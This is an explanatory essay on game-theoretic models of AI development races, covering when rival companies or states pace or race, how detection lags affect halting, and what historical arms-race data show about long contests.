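Suppose α is 10 percent a year, β is 6 percent and safety work advances at half of full speed. If both sides race instead of pacing, their incomes grow faster by 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2 percentage points a year. If the hazard from racing is below 2 percent a year, racing is worth more to them than safety, so pacing can't last.

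A higher hazard makes pacing better for both sides, but either may still be unwilling to slow down alone. A leader that slows to the speed of safety work while its rival keeps racing loses 0.5 × 10 = 5 percentage points of growth a year. If the hazard is above 5 percent, the leader gains by slowing down anyway, at least until its rival catches up. Between 2 and 5 percent, racing and pacing are both equilibria. At a hazard of 3 percent and a discount rate of 5 percent, for example, permanent pacing is worth 33 times a side's current yearly income and permanent racing 25 times, but a side that expects its rival to race still does best by racing too.

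In general, the lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper one is (1 − g)α. Both fall as safety work speeds up:

| Speed of safety work (share of full speed) | Racing only | Racing or pacing | Pacing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | below 3% | 3% to 7.5% | above 7.5% |
| 50% | below 2% | 2% to 5% | above 5% |
| 75% | below 1% | 1% to 2.5% | above 2.5% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 0.4% to 1% | above 1% |

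Faster safety work favours pacing because a side that keeps pace with it gives up less growth. It also makes racing less dangerous, because a racing side doesn't get as far beyond what is safe, but Fudenberg and Koh prove that the effect on growth matters more. Both sides may still race even when safety work advances almost as fast as AI, if the hazard is proportional to capability's lead over safety and rises slowly enough as that lead grows.

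### Why patience favours pacing

Patience does not affect the cutoffs when the hazard is constant, but it does when the hazard grows as capability pulls further ahead of safety, because the most dangerous years of a race then come late. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises by half a percentage point with each year of racing. The constant hazard that would make racing equally attractive, which Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard, is 5.3 percent at a discount rate of 5 percent, 3.9 percent at 10 percent, and 1.7 percent at 30 percent. With safety work at half of full speed, the most patient sides can only pace, those in between can race or pace, and the least patient can only race.

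The model has no end date, but a yearly chance of ending can represent the contest's expected length. If income from the contest stops when it ends, that chance adds to the discount rate, as it did for up-front testing. Two states with a discount rate of 5 percent that expect the contest to last four years behave as though their rate were 30 percent, so they race. If they expect it to last twenty years, the effective rate is 10 percent and pacing becomes possible. If they expect it never to end, racing is no longer an equilibrium. This strongly supports the idea that a long contest encourages restraint, but the support would weaken if the state ahead at the end took a large prize.

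Pacing requires little trust in this version because each side sees the other's capability and can respond at once, so a side that speeds up gets no head start. Fudenberg and Koh show that, for hazards up to the upper cutoff, the threat of permanent racing can sustain permanent pacing whenever both sides prefer the pacing.

Pacing is sometimes less profitable than another equilibrium, in which the two sides take turns pushing ahead of safety. Both can earn more this way in the example with a constant hazard of 3 percent and a discount rate of 5 percent. A side can therefore want to cooperate with its rival and still accept some danger.

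Racing in this model also doesn't always mean cutting a safety corner. With a constant hazard, a developer with no rival would race at any hazard below the upper cutoff, because no competitor's progress would offset its gains. Two rivals can therefore restrain each other at hazards that a single developer would accept. The result might change if developers counted harm to the public, which the model leaves out.

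### Capabilities hidden before deployment

AI developers use some models internally before anyone outside knows what those models can do. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the capability. A side that secretly speeds up can therefore build a lead before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead even if both race afterwards.

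Pacing can survive longer delays when the hazard is higher. With the same growth rates, a discount rate of 5 percent and a constant hazard of 3 percent, pacing survives delays of less than about 12 years. At a hazard of 2.2 percent the limit is about two years, and at 2.05 percent about seven months. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing survives any delay. If all the rates were ten times as high, as they might be when AI is advancing very fast, these limits would be one-tenth as long.

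Secrecy is therefore most damaging when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting an outside group, such as the AI evaluator METR, follow progress inside companies and report it before deployment. States would find this harder to accept than companies would, since an inspector of military systems might learn things their rival could use.

The model also makes pacing look easier than it would be, because it assumes that both sides know exactly how much capability is safe and that safety work advances at the same speed whatever they spend on it. If two governments disagreed about the safe level, one could believe it was pacing while its rival saw it as racing.

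### How much of the motive is the contest itself

Even a patient developer may race, because some of the harm falls on others or because it wants to win. To measure these motives in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the cumulative disaster hazard before a company accepts it. Under a common rule that serves the three companies' joint interest, a reduction of 0.25 percent is enough. A racing company requires 8.3 percent, 33 times as much:

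| Motive for speed | Required reduction per month | Source of the motive |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | 0.25% | Delay makes the company's income arrive later |
| Harm to others | 0.50% | Each company counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds |
| The contest | 7.5% | Delay lowers the company's chance of winning the commercial prize |

Harm to others matters more than its own row suggests, because it multiplies the other motives. If each company counted all the hazard from its own research, it would require a reduction of 2.75 percent instead of 8.3. Gan therefore also removes one motive at a time to see what happens to the total risk:

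| Case | Share of computing power used for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 75% |
| Harm to others removed | 3.1% | 33% |
| Contest removed | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it second, after harm to others, closes only 39 percent, for an average of 65 percent. If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, these figures fall to 69, 20 and 44 percent. The contest is a large part of the motive in every case, but its share depends heavily on how dangerous AI is and which motive Gan removes first.

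Gan assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, then worked out how strong the contest must be to make them do so. These figures therefore don't measure how competitive real companies are. The 7.5 percent is the part that discounting and harm to others couldn't explain. The calculation does show that these two motives alone are far too weak to produce a race that fast.

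Patience does little to slow such a race. Even with a discount rate of zero, a racing company would require a 7.5 percent reduction for each month of delay. Patience also does little with two competitors, the case most relevant to the United States and China. They would require a 5 percent reduction, of which the contest accounts for 4.5.

The value of a head start makes a much bigger difference. In the main case, arriving a year earlier multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. If a head start mattered half as much, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 percent, and if it mattered twice as much, it would rise to 81 percent. Expecting decades of competition would slow the race if rivals could copy each other quickly enough to make early leads unimportant, but it wouldn't help much if early leads lasted.

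Better safety work also reduces risk less in Gan's model than one might expect. When all three companies must spend 25 percent of their computing power on safety instead of 5, they also raise the share they spend on capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent under a common rule with the same safety spending. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety work favours pacing, but their model includes a speed at which development is completely safe, and better safety work raises that speed. Gan's companies never reach a point where development is completely safe. As safety research lowers the remaining danger, they gain less from waiting, so they speed up.

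A company that slows down alone achieves fairly little. If one of the three adopts the pace of the common rule, the other two cut capability research only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and this drop is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. The company that slowed down would also gain by speeding up again.

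## Who slows down first when a disaster would hit both

In Gan's model, competitors respond only weakly when one company slows down alone. Going first would make more sense if the rival then stopped too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with that exchange and ask what goes wrong when each side would like both to stop.

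### When each side can see the other stop

In the model, two developers advance at the same speed until each stops for good. A developer's income rises as its own technology improves and falls as its rival's does. While either is still advancing, both face a risk of disaster that depends on how advanced the leading technology is, and a disaster permanently ends both incomes. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and each keeps the income from what it has built. The model doesn't include testing, so the closest equivalent to cutting a safety corner is advancing past the point where a developer with no rival would stop.

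Suppose a year of progress raises a developer's income by 10 percent if its rival stands still. The hazard starts at 2 percent a year and grows at a continuous rate of 20 percent a year. More progress is worth the risk until the hazard reaches 10 percent, which takes about eight years. Past that point, the *threshold*, each developer would want to stop if the other did.

If each side sees immediately what the other does, neither goes past the threshold. Once one side stops there, the other stops too out of self-interest, because the extra income from going on alone isn't worth the risk. Either side can therefore end the danger at once by stopping, which is better for it than continuing even if its rival would stand still. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this holds in every equilibrium. One side may stop early and let the other get somewhat further ahead, but the leader still stops before the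 threshold.

Stopping at the threshold can still be much too late. Suppose each year of a rival's progress also lowers a developer's income by 6 percent. When both advance, their incomes grow by only 4 percent a year, so both would do better to stop when the hazard reaches 4 percent, after three and a half years. The chance of a disaster by then is about 10 percent, compared with 33 percent if they continue to the threshold.

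A developer with no rival would also go on for eight years in this example, so neither side is cutting a safety corner. But rivalry can prolong development, as in one of the paper's examples, where two developers divide a growing prize according to how advanced each is. With moderate competition, a developer whose rival never gets started stops after 1.9 years, while two active rivals can go on for 3.5 years, which raises the chance of disaster from 44 to 78 percent.

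The race also lasts longer when the hazard grows more slowly. If the hazard in the first example grew at 5 percent a year instead of 20, the developers would reach the threshold after 32 years instead of eight. The hazard would be lower at every date, but the chance of a disaster before they stopped would rise from 33 to 80 percent.

### When the news arrives late

Now suppose a developer learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay, called the detection lag. Until its rival finds out, a developer that stops first loses income as the rival keeps advancing, and it still faces the hazard.

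Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a race that is already past the threshold. Taking a year as the unit of time, the discount rate is 10 percent and the hazard is 1, which means that a disaster arrives after one year on average. A developer's own progress raises its income at a rate of 50 percent a year, and its rival's progress lowers it at 25 percent. Racing until disaster strikes is worth 1.18 times a developer's current yearly income. Stopping first, against a rival that races until it gets the news, is worth the following:

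| Average detection lag | Value of stopping first (in years of current income) |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0 |
| 1 month | 9.1 |
| 1 year | 4.7 |
| 5 years | 1.9 |
| 15 years | 1.18 |
| 30 years | 0.96 |

The break-even detection lag is 15 years, or a detection rate of 1/15 a year. If detection is slower than that, racing forever is an equilibrium, because neither side gains by stopping first. Stopping together is also an equilibrium, so slow monitoring makes ruin possible but not certain.

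Fifteen years is a surprisingly long lag. It gives the rival only about a 6 percent chance of noticing before a disaster happens. A developer is willing to accept those odds because the alternative, racing at a hazard this high, is worth so little.

In general, the longest average lag at which stopping first is worthwhile is

(hazard − own gain + loss to the rival's progress)/(discount rate × own gain).

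The limit is 16 years if the hazard is a more moderate 12 percent, the own gain is 10 percent, the loss is 6 percent and the discount rate is 5 percent. It falls to four years if the discount rate is 20 percent. The limit is longer for a more patient state because the reward for stopping first is a safe income that lasts many years.

This formula can include the expected length of the contest, as for pacing, if we assume that the income and the risk both stop when the contest ends. A state that expects the contest to last another 20 years would then stop first if the average lag were no more than eight years. If it expected only two more years, the limit would be about a year and a half. A state is therefore more willing to stop first when it expects a long contest, provided it believes that its rival will follow.

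### Why each side would rather stop second

Even when a side would rather stop first than race forever, it does better by stopping second. The side that holds out keeps improving its technology while its rival stands still, and it can stop safely once it learns that the rival has stopped. Past the threshold, the race therefore becomes a war of attrition in which each side waits for the other to stop first.

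Fast detection makes the prize for holding out small. In the paper's example, with an average lag of one month, a developer whose rival has just stopped can expect 9.6 years of current income, while the rival can expect 9.1. The prize is therefore about half a year's income. While both race, each side loses value at a rate of 7.5 years' income per year, so joint racing wipes out the prize within about 26 days. As in Maynard Smith's model, a small prize and heavy losses from staying in lead to quick concessions.

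Fudenberg and Koh prove that, with fast enough detection, the expected overshoot past the threshold is at most on the order of the average lag. This upper limit can still be many times the lag. In their example, where the proof applies only if the average lag is below about 20 days, the limit is 22 weeks for an average lag of one week and 15 days for an average lag of one day. The real overshoot could be much smaller, but at a hazard of 1 a year, 22 weeks of racing would carry about a one-in-three chance of disaster.

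### A rival that might never stop

A developer may also doubt that its rival would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each side is either rational, and so willing to stop once it knows that the other has, or determined to race forever. Neither side knows which kind of rival it faces. Fudenberg and Koh measure trust by the odds that the rival is rational, which are the chance that it is rational divided by the chance that it isn't. Odds of 0.09 correspond to a chance of about 8 percent.

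There are now two ways to end the race. Both sides can stop together at an agreed moment, without waiting for proof, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. At odds of 0.09, the options have these values, again in years of current income:

| Average detection lag | Stop together | Wait for proof that the rival stopped | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
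| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 1 month | 1.51 | 1.87 | 1.43 | 1.18 |

With a three-year lag, waiting for proof takes too long to be attractive, so two rational sides can stop together. They can also race forever, because neither is willing to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh call this the middle zone of trust.

With a one-year lag, proof arrives soon enough that each side would rather wait for it than stop first. Because both wait, neither stops and the proof never comes. Stopping first is still worth less than racing, so the only equilibrium in this range, the low zone, is for both sides to race forever, which makes disaster certain.

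With a one-month lag, stopping first is worth more than racing. In this high zone, there are equilibria in which one rational side stops and the other follows. Two rational sides could still each wait forever for the other to stop, but the probability of this is at most 38 percent at these odds. The limit would be 0.3 percent if each side thought its rival had an even chance of being rational.

Better monitoring therefore makes the race harder to stop at first, and helps only once detection is fast enough. At odds of 0.09, joint stopping breaks down once the detection rate rises above 0.43 a year, an average lag of about 28 months. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only at a rate of 1.79, or a lag of just under seven months. An inspection agreement that cut the lag from three years to one would remove joint stopping, the only way out of the race, because a one-year lag is still too long to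 make stopping first worthwhile.

In the paper's example, this happens only if the chance that the rival is rational is between about 7 and 12 percent. Above that range, faster monitoring makes stopping first worthwhile before joint stopping breaks down. Below about 5 percent, no amount of monitoring makes stopping first worthwhile.

The result is less worrying under the more moderate rates used earlier, with a hazard of 12 percent. The harmful range then covers chances of roughly 52 to 62 percent, which are more plausible beliefs about a rival government, but it involves very slow monitoring. At 57 percent, joint stopping fails once the average lag drops below about 11 years, and stopping first becomes worthwhile below about seven. If two states could detect a halt within a year on average, each would need to be 90 percent sure of the other to stop together, but only 26 percent sure to stop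 first. Good monitoring mostly changes the solution from a simultaneous halt to one where one state stops first.

### Time past the threshold

Doubt about the rival has the opposite effect in Levin's war of attrition, where a small chance of facing a stubborn opponent usually makes the weaker side quit on the first day. Quitting spares that side a contest it would probably lose. In *Racing to Ruin*, a developer that quits gives up income and is still exposed to the disaster its rival may cause. A state can win an ordinary war of attrition by appearing ready to go on forever, but here that reputation does harm because it convinces the rival that stopping first would be pointless.

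A long contest past the threshold is therefore a failure in itself, because in this model each extra year exposes both sides to a disaster they would have made concessions to avoid. In an ordinary war of attrition, extra years waste money, but the winner still gets a prize. In the example with a hazard that grows at 20 percent a year, the total chance of disaster is 33 percent at the threshold in year eight. If neither side stops, it reaches 63 percent by year 12 and 85 percent by year 15.

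Before the threshold, the income each side gains by continuing still outweighs the risk to it. A government that expects decades of rivalry can't tell from the length alone whether those years will come before or after the threshold. It would have to know how the hazard compares with the gains from further progress, which Fudenberg and Koh assume both sides know exactly.

### If stopping doesn't end the danger

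The hazard in the main model comes only from developing the technology, so it vanishes when development stops. A state that stopped building stronger systems would probably keep using the ones it had. In the first version of the paper, from July 2026, Fudenberg and Koh consider a hazard that stays at its highest level after both sides stop. Stopping then only prevents the hazard from growing further, and a developer goes on until

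own gain = yearly increase in the hazard/(discount rate + hazard).

The developers stop after 4.6 years if their own gain is 10 percent, the discount rate is 5 percent, and the hazard starts at 2 percent and grows at 20 percent a year. This is sooner than the eight years in the main model because each increase in danger is now permanent.

With a constant background hazard of 10 percent a year that neither side can remove, the developers can go on for ten years instead of 4.6, even though the technology is more dangerous throughout. The risk already in place leaves each with less of a future to protect, which Fudenberg and Koh describe as having "nothing left to lose". A state that had already put risky systems in charge of its power grid or its weapons could be in this position, and it would have less reason to be careful with the next system.

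The danger might also depend on how many developers are still advancing. If one developer alone creates half the hazard that two do, the limit in the eight-year example moves to eleven and a half years. The side that stops first makes the race safer for the other, which might encourage the other to continue.

### From companies to states

Fudenberg and Koh's model is about companies, and only a footnote mentions states, suggesting that the model may also apply to the United States and China. The model fits states least well on whether one can see that the other has stopped.

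In the model, reports that a state has stopped arrive late but are always true. In practice, a state checking whether its rival has stopped must look for an absence of activity, and the rival could close its visible data centres while working in hidden ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Hundreds of thousands to millions of the rest have no known owner.

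*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to evade verification. A fake halt would do much more damage than a slow signal, because the argument for stopping first depends on the second side believing the evidence that the first has stopped.

The time needed to find a secret programme roughly indicates the detection lag between states, since a government can't be confident of a halt until it has searched for about that long. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) describes monitoring meant to find a covert training run within two years, even if the evader hides its chips behind the electricity meters of large factories or other big users. An average lag of two years would be well inside the 16-year limit in the moderate example, but in the paper's own example at odds of 0.09, it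 falls in the range where racing forever is the only equilibrium. Whether such monitoring is enough therefore depends on how dangerous the race is and how much the states trust each other.

The lag in detection may also grow during a long contest. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if dangerous systems come to need fewer chips, hidden sites will be the first thing inspectors can no longer find, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. Fudenberg and Koh assume a constant detection rate. If the rate falls over time, two states that would have been willing to stop early might later both be afraid to stop first.

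Governments may also refuse the inspections that would shorten the lag. Gan cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a state's security. Gan's model includes the cost of monitoring but not this danger.

Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that stopping is irreversible also fits states poorly. They assume it because a company that halts loses its teams and infrastructure, and rebuilding them may cost too much. A state that halts can keep its chips, its trained models and many of its engineers, and a new government can reverse the decision. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a halt that would last only until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. One suggested condition for lifting it is that alignment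 research has a record of success over several years.

The proof that both sides stop by the threshold no longer works if a side can resume after stopping. In the July version of their paper, Fudenberg and Koh note that the threat to resume could keep both sides racing past the threshold, but could also support stopping well before it, as it does in their model of pacing. A state risks less by stopping first if it can resume when its rival doesn't follow, but a rival's halt is also less reassuring because the rival can resume too.

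The more evenly matched two states are, the less time one that halts would have to resume before the other catches up. In Gan's example, a country six months behind would take 12 months to catch a halted leader, but only 4.4 months if it had as much computing power as the leader. Deterring it would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Two nearly equal powers would therefore need much faster detection than a clear leader and a distant rival.

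A state could make its halt harder to reverse by giving up something it would take years to replace. Koopmanschap and Barten think a halt in advanced AI chip production is feasible, since only a handful of companies can make the chips or the equipment needed to make them. Such a halt still wouldn't be permanent, and it would leave existing chips in place.

States also have more to lose than companies. In the model, a developer loses only its income in a disaster, while a government would presumably also count the lives of its citizens. If a state considers a disaster three times as bad as losing its income from AI, it will want to stop at a third of the hazard. In the first example, that moves the threshold from eight years to about two and a half. This is the best reason to think that the model overestimates how much hazard two states would accept.

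Shared danger doesn't guarantee that either state will slow down, because competition can outweigh the fear of loss. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that once the market is large enough, companies race towards AGI even though they expect to be worse off when they reach it. Some disasters would also mostly hurt the state that caused them. If a failed military system killed only its owner's soldiers, the rival would have no reason to prevent it by stopping, and might even benefit.

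Governments are also likely to disagree about the danger, which could matter more than irrationality. Suppose one state thinks the hazard is a quarter as large as its rival thinks it is. In the eight-year example, the less worried state would want to continue for 15 years, even if its rival had already stopped. For seven of those years, the more worried state couldn't tell whether the less worried state would ever stop.

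## What data on past arms races show about their length

The models give conflicting answers about whether a long contest makes states more careful, so historical evidence should help. The largest body of it concerns *arms races*, in which two rival states quickly build up military strength in response to each other. Political scientists have identified dozens of arms races from 1816 onward and have argued for decades about whether they lead to war. The data record wars but not whether states skipped safety tests, so they provide only indirect evidence about safety.

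### Richardson's equations

The standard model comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, who set it out in *Generalized Foreign Politics* (1939). Let x and y be the two states' stocks of arms. Each state arms faster the more its rival has, and more slowly the more it already has to pay for:

yearly change in x = ky − ax + g

yearly change in y = lx − by + h

Here k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms, and a and b how heavily its own arms burden it. The grievances, g and h, would make a state arm even if its rival had nothing. The race levels off if

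a × b > k × l,

and otherwise both stocks keep growing. One calm state can be enough to stop a race. If both burdens are 0.3, one state's reaction is 0.5 and the other's is 0.1, the reactions multiply to 0.05, which is below 0.09, so the race levels off.

Now suppose two identical states start with no arms, a burden of 0.3 and a grievance of 10:

| Reaction to the rival | Arms of each after 5 years | After 10 years | After 30 years | Final level |
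|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 39 | 63 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.28 | 48 | 91 | 226 | 500 |
| 0.35 | 57 | 130 | 696 | none |

The race in the middle row is stable, but after 30 years it is still less than halfway to its final level. A stable race can therefore last a long time, and after five years it would be hard to tell whether a race was stable or runaway.

The states in this model react to each other's actual arms, which real governments rarely know. Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, reports that in 1914 the Germans thought the French army had 121,000 more men than their own, while the French thought the German army had 134,000 more than theirs. With the values in the first row of the table, two states that overestimated each other's arms by more than half would react as if k and l were above 0.3, and their race would grow without limit instead of levelling off.

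Richardson's equations have no variable for safety. A missile that engineers have tested for five years counts the same as one they have never fired. One could treat testing as part of a weapon's cost, so that skipping it reduces the burden. If the burden fell from 0.3 to 0.19 for both states in the first row, that race would also grow without limit. But the model can't predict whether they would skip the tests, because its states react mechanically and don't weigh choices.

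### Huntington's claim about length

Richardson's model also doesn't show when a race turns into a war. Huntington, a political scientist at Harvard, thought this depended partly on how long the race had lasted. He wrote that if the two sides' grievances are fairly equal, the likelihood of war tends to "vary inversely with the length of the arms race".

He thought the start was the most dangerous time, because one state is trying to change the balance of power. Its rival may attack before the balance shifts. Or the rival may react too late and arm in a panic, which tempts the first state to fight while it is still ahead. If the two get past this stage, each comes to expect the other's regular increases. Eventually they settle their differences, or one side accepts that it can't win.

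Huntington listed 13 races and admitted that his choices might seem arbitrary. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted the article in 1987, its editors added how each race had ended. The 12 that were over by then are below, with lengths calculated from Huntington's dates:

| Rivals | Dates | Years | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| France and Germany (land) | 1911–1914 | 3 | war |
| France and Germany (land) | 1934–1939 | 5 | war |
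| Britain and Germany (air) | 1934–1939 | 5 | war |
| Japan and the United States (naval) | 1916–1922 | 6 | treaty |
| Soviet Union and Germany (land) | 1934–1941 | 7 | war |
| Japan and the United States (naval) | 1934–1941 | 7 | war |
| Argentina and Chile (naval) | 1890–1902 | 12 | treaty |
| Britain and Germany (naval) | 1898–1912 | 14 | petered out |
| Britain and the United States (naval) | 1916–1930 | 14 | treaty |
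| France and Germany (land) | 1874–1894 | 20 | petered out |
| Britain against France and Russia (naval) | 1884–1904 | 20 | petered out |
| Britain and France (naval) | 1840–1866 | 26 | petered out |

Five of the six shortest races ended in war, and none of the six longest did. This is weaker support than it looks, because war ends a race, so the races that lead to war can be short for that reason alone. Suppose the danger of war were a constant 5 percent a year, and every race that avoided war ended after exactly 20 years. The races that ended in war would last about eight years on average and the others 20, even though a race would be just as dangerous in its nineteenth year as in its first.

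Comparing the danger per year avoids this problem. The first seven years of the 12 races add up to 75 years of racing, with five wars. The later years add up to 64, with no wars, whereas the earlier rate would have produced about four. But four of the five races that ended in war ended in the Second World War. Counting each world war once leaves two wars in the first 75 years, and at that rate the chance of seeing none in the next 64 would be about 18 percent. The seven-year cutoff also makes the evidence for Huntington's claim look stronger, because it was chosen by looking at when the wars began.

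A race's recorded length and outcome also depend on when it is said to have ended. Huntington dated the end of the naval race between Britain and Germany to 1912, when it slackened. The two countries went to war in 1914, and using that year instead would make it a 16-year race that ended in war.

Huntington's thirteenth race, between the United States and the Soviet Union, is better evidence, because he was writing only 12 years after it began. The race went on for another three decades without a war between the two countries. Fear of nuclear weapons could explain the absence of war just as well as the length of the race could.

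### Races in numbers and races in quality

Huntington also distinguished races in numbers, in which states build more of the same weapons, from races in quality, in which they replace their weapons with better kinds. He thought races in numbers were more likely to end in war, because they cost more every year and the side with more resources eventually takes a permanent lead. A new kind of weapon gives the side that is behind another chance to compete, and rivals tend to develop it at about the same time. France launched its first ironclad warship in November 1859, and Britain launched one in December 1860. New weapons also replace old ones, so the total cost need not rise. As ironclads replaced wooden ships, British naval spending fell from £12.8 million in 1859 to under £11 million in 1867.

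Huntington expected the burden of a race in numbers to keep growing until people in one country demanded an end to it, by war if negotiation failed. A long race in numbers could therefore become more dangerous again.

Competition over AI is mostly a race in quality, which by Huntington's reasoning makes war less likely but may be worse for testing. In a race in numbers, he wrote, governments mainly ask how much to build, while in a race in quality they ask how soon to replace what they have. He compared a race in quality to a series of hundred-yard dashes, which get shorter as innovation speeds up. A state could expect decades of rivalry and still have only a year or two to get each new system into service, which would make every month of testing seem like a serious delay. But Huntington also thought that a lead in quality never lasts, which supports Arbel and Tokson's view that a state loses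 little from a short delay. He didn't discuss testing, so his article doesn't settle which effect is stronger.

The 1987 reprint's editors suggested that the cause might run the other way, with a government's expectations determining which kind of race it runs. A government that expects war soon needs weapons it can already build, while one that expects years of peace has time for long research. In the debate over Huntington's thesis, this is the closest anyone comes to addressing how the expected length of a contest affects behaviour, and it suggests that a government expecting a long contest gives its engineers more time. But the editors offered it only as common sense, without data.

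*The US/Soviet Arms Competition* (Jennings, 1974) applies the distinction between races in numbers and races in quality to the Cold War. Jennings, a colonel at the US National War College, counted a race in numbers only if arms grew by an average of at least 5 percent a year for three years or more, the rival responded in kind, and tension rose. He counted a race in quality only if new kinds of weapons replaced the old about every five years. He found an intense race in numbers from 1949 to 1953 and a moderate one from 1961 to 1968, with a shift towards quality over time. Both states' defence spending roughly tripled in the 25 years after 1947, but from the mid-1950s the burden on their populations fell because their economies were also growing.

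Jennings concluded that the Cold War gave Huntington's thesis "qualified support". The arms race was long and increasingly focused on the quality of weapons, so this single case can't show whether its length or the focus on quality mattered. The French political thinker Raymond Aron, whom Jennings cites, disagreed with Huntington and saw new technology as the main threat to coexistence between the superpowers.

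### Do arms races lead to war?

Later researchers counted many more cases, but they mostly compared disputes that followed an arms race with disputes that didn't. Michael Wallace started this line of research in 1979 with *Arms Races and Escalation*, a study of 99 disputes between major powers. He found that war almost always followed if the two sides had been in an arms race, and almost never otherwise.

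Critics objected that they couldn't reproduce the index Wallace used to identify a race, and that it might also pick up one-sided build-ups. He had also split the world wars into many separate pairs of states, so a few wars supplied most of his evidence. Paul Diehl corrected for these problems in 1983 and found no statistically significant link between arms races and war. Susan Sample tried several indexes and lists of disputes in 1997 and found a link, though it was much weaker than Wallace's.

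All three started from disputes, so they left out any arms race that prevented one. In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) identified races among rival states from 1816 to 1993 without looking at whether a dispute followed. They still found that races made disputes and wars more likely. They also tried to allow for the possibility that hostility causes both the arms race and the war.

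Miller's *Mutual Military Build-Ups and War* (2025), a data set made for teaching, rebuilds their list with newer figures and covers 2,324 confrontations between rivals. Miller's results can be set beside those of the earlier studies by comparing how often a dispute or confrontation became a war:

| Study | After an arms race | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
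| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Apart from Wallace's, the figures are fairly consistent. War follows about a fifth to a quarter of arms races, which is two to three times as often as without one. Part of that difference probably arises because states arm when they expect a war.

By contrast, increases in military spending in general have not been followed by more conflict. *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) covers 161 countries over 75 years. When a country raised its spending by 12 percent, about the average yearly change, its risk of conflict didn't rise in the next few years. Ten years later the risk was lower by about 2 percent of its average level, and the effect was nearly the same after 20 years. The fall was in civil conflicts, with no significant effect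 on direct conflict between two states.

This doesn't contradict the work on arms races, because Benmelech and Monteiro count any rise in spending, whether or not a rival was also arming. Their figures of 10 and 20 years measure the time since a single increase, not the length of a race.

### Why the data miss long contests

peacesciencer's *Conventional Arms Races During Periods of Rivalry*, a file in a software package for political scientists, gives the first and last year of each of the 71 races that Gibler and colleagues identified. In principle, anyone could use these dates to test Huntington's claim about length. In practice, the lengths depend heavily on the rules for counting a race.

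Two states count as being in an arms race only if both increase their military spending or personnel by at least 8 percent a year for at least three years, and historical evidence suggests they were responding to each other. A military that grows at 8 percent a year is 26 percent bigger after three years, 4.7 times as big after 20 and ten times as big after 30. Few states could keep that up for decades, so most of the arms races that meet this definition are short.

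In some of the best-known long contests, average growth in military spending was below the 8 percent threshold. Jennings, citing Richardson's figures, puts growth for eight major powers at about 7 percent a year between 1883 and 1913, and at about 14 percent in the last few years before the First World War. From 1947 to 1973, US spending grew by about 6 percent a year and Soviet spending by 5 to 7 percent. Data based on the 8 percent rule would show a contest like the Cold War as a few short races with gaps between them. The finding that arms races make war more likely therefore applies to bursts of rapid arming, and is weak evidence about steady competition over decades.

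The start and end dates also involve judgement. Miller left out a race between China and Japan from 1940 to 1944 because the two countries were already at war, and a 1970s race between Somalia and Ethiopia because the data showed only one year of Somali build-up. Miller cut races off once a war was clearly under way, and often added a year when one side had started or stopped before the other. An extra year makes a three-year race a third longer, though it makes little difference to a 20-year race.

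### An old rivalry can contain a new race

*Just Part of the Game?* (Rider, Findley and Diehl, 2011) found that arms races raise the chance of war only when they come late in a *rivalry*, the longer hostile relationship between two states. This seems to conflict with Huntington's claim that war is more likely early in a race.

Huntington's findings and those of Rider and colleagues conflict partly because Huntington measured time from the start of the race, while Rider and colleagues measured it from the start of the rivalry. The race between France and Germany that began in 1911 ended in war after only three years, which is early by Huntington's measure. But the war came late in the rivalry, which was more than 40 years old and had already included a 20-year race that ended peacefully.

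Huntington's own list contains several such cases. In five of his 12 completed races, at least two of the countries had already raced each other in an earlier entry on the list. Four of those five ended in war, compared with only one of the seven races between new opponents, the one between Germany and the Soviet Union. The list supports the later finding about as well as it supports Huntington's. It can't show whether prior rivalry or length matters more, because most of the repeat races were also short and every race that ended in war ended in one of the two world wars.

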